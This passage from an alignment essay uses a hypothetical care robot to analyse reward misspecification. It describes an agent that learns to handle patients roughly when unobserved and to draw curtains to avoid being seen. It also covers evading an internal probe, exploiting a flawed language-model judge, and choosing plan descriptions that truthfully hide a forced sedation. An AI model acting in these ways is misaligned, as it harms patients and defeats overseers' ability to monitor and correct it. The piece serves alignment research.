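Reward creates the same ambiguity. Suppose rough handling saves the robot time worth 1, but it loses 4 if anybody sees. If the chance of being seen is q, rough handling is worth 1 − 4q, so the robot gains from it whenever that chance is below 25 percent. The robot will be gentle on an open ward and rough in a side room, and it has a reason to draw the curtains so that nobody sees. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that an agent trained this way will learn "don't get caught" rather than "don't do bad things". His prediction is about powerful agents, but simple ones have the same incentive.

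Engineers could partly fix this by hiding a pressure-sensitive dummy behind the curtain and penalising the robot for bruising it, much as putting the coin in random places helped the agents in CoinRun. The robot could then no longer do well by avoiding only the harms a nurse would see. But "harm that somebody eventually discovers" would still fit every label, because the engineers find out when the robot bruises the dummy.

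A probe has an advantage over a hidden camera because the robot's own world model may predict the bruise behind the curtain even if no person ever learns of it. If engineers train a probe on obvious cases, and it also responds to bruises that the robot expects to go unseen, they can penalise the plan itself. Byrnes favours a similar approach, and in his work on “The Era of Experience” he suggests that the reward system in human brains depends partly on what a person is thinking, not just on what they do. However, an agent trained against a probe could avoid the penalty by representing the same harmful plan in a way that the probe misses.

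### Adding a language model

Language can be introduced while the robot is still forming its concepts. Rane and colleagues point to Imagen, which generates pictures from descriptions. Its developers kept a pretrained text network fixed and trained the rest of the system to connect images with the text network's existing rich representations. Rane and colleagues compare this to how children, in Carey's theory, gradually fill in the meaning of words.

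A care robot could similarly learn to predict the nurses' written notes along with its camera images. A network can more easily predict a note that says "moved without her agreement" if it represents whether she agreed, so the robot would learn the distinction and the word together. It could also ask people about unclear cases. Rane and colleagues stress that people constantly fix misunderstandings in conversation, and none of the other methods allows this. But learning to predict the word "agreement" doesn't give the robot a reason to wait for agreement, just as learning to predict complaints didn't.

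Engineers could supply the reason by having a language model read a description of what the robot did and score it against the principle. This resembles the second stage of Constitutional AI, and it solves part of the problem with coded rewards, because the language model can recognise that a box ticked by mistake isn't consent.

Byrnes doubts that such a judge could train a powerful agent from scratch. Chatbot developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its pretrained behaviour, so the judge acts as what he calls a "gentle thumb on the scale". In the ideal case, the probability of an answer y after training is proportional to

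π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is its probability after pretraining, r(y) is the judge's score and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the judge gives a good answer 5 points but mistakenly gives 10 to a page that repeats the word "bean". The pretrained model writes the good answer 1 percent of the time and the page of beans with probability 10⁻²⁰. If β is 1, the good answer remains trillions of times more likely, and nobody ever notices the judge's mistake. If β is 0.1, the page of beans becomes about 5,000 times more likely than the good answer.

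An agent that starts with random movements has no sensible behaviour to stay close to. Byrnes says that with a strong penalty for departing from its starting behaviour, it would never get beyond "writhing around". So the judge has to shape everything the agent does, and training will exploit any mistakes the judge makes.

*Foom & Doom 2* argues that a better reinforcement learning algorithm would pursue a strange goal competently. Byrnes is answering an imagined objection that a language model trained against a flawed judge gets worse at everything and produces something harmless, like a page of beans, which gives little reason to expect a dangerous agent. He replies that current reinforcement learning works well only in certain settings, such as chess. Nobody has built the general agent he has in mind, so his claim remains a forecast, but the CoinRun agents already show that a learner can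 pursue the wrong goal without losing its skills.

His objection applies less to a robot whose acting part is a pretrained language model or starts by imitating people. Such a robot begins with sensible behaviour, so light training by a judge may be enough, though it is no longer really a non-linguistic agent.

Even a perfect judge can't give the acting part a concept it has no way to apply. Suppose that half the sedated patients agreed to the move beforehand. The judge reads transcripts of their conversations and is always right about who agreed, but the robot has only a camera, and the patients all look alike to it. Moving a patient earns 1, and the judge subtracts a penalty if the patient never agreed.

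| Penalty | Expected reward for moving a sedated patient | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | To move all of them |
| 3 | 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5 | To move none of them |

The robot has no microphone, so penalties cannot teach it to move only the patients who agreed. If it had one, it could learn to tell which patients agreed, or it could learn a substitute, such as whether the patient said "yes".

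Engineers could avoid relying on what the robot has learned by having the language model check every plan before the robot acts. The combined system then has a usable concept of consent, even though the robot alone doesn't. This restores the precondition for following a written principle better than any of the other methods, as long as the language model can stop the robot and correctly identify what it is about to do.

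The robot's plan is hard to understand because it is a list of numbers that something has to turn into words. "The robot lifts the patient into a wheelchair" is accurate whether or not she consented. Koepke and colleagues found that vision and language models agree on broad categories but not on fine details, and consent often depends on the details. Byrnes adds that if an agent has spent six months learning about its work, an overseer that hasn't done the same can't judge one of its decisions in isolation.

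In searching for a plan that the judge approves, the robot will also tend to find plans whose descriptions leave out the objectionable part. For example, "Give the patient something to help her rest, then take her to her appointment" could truthfully describe sedating a patient who had refused to go.
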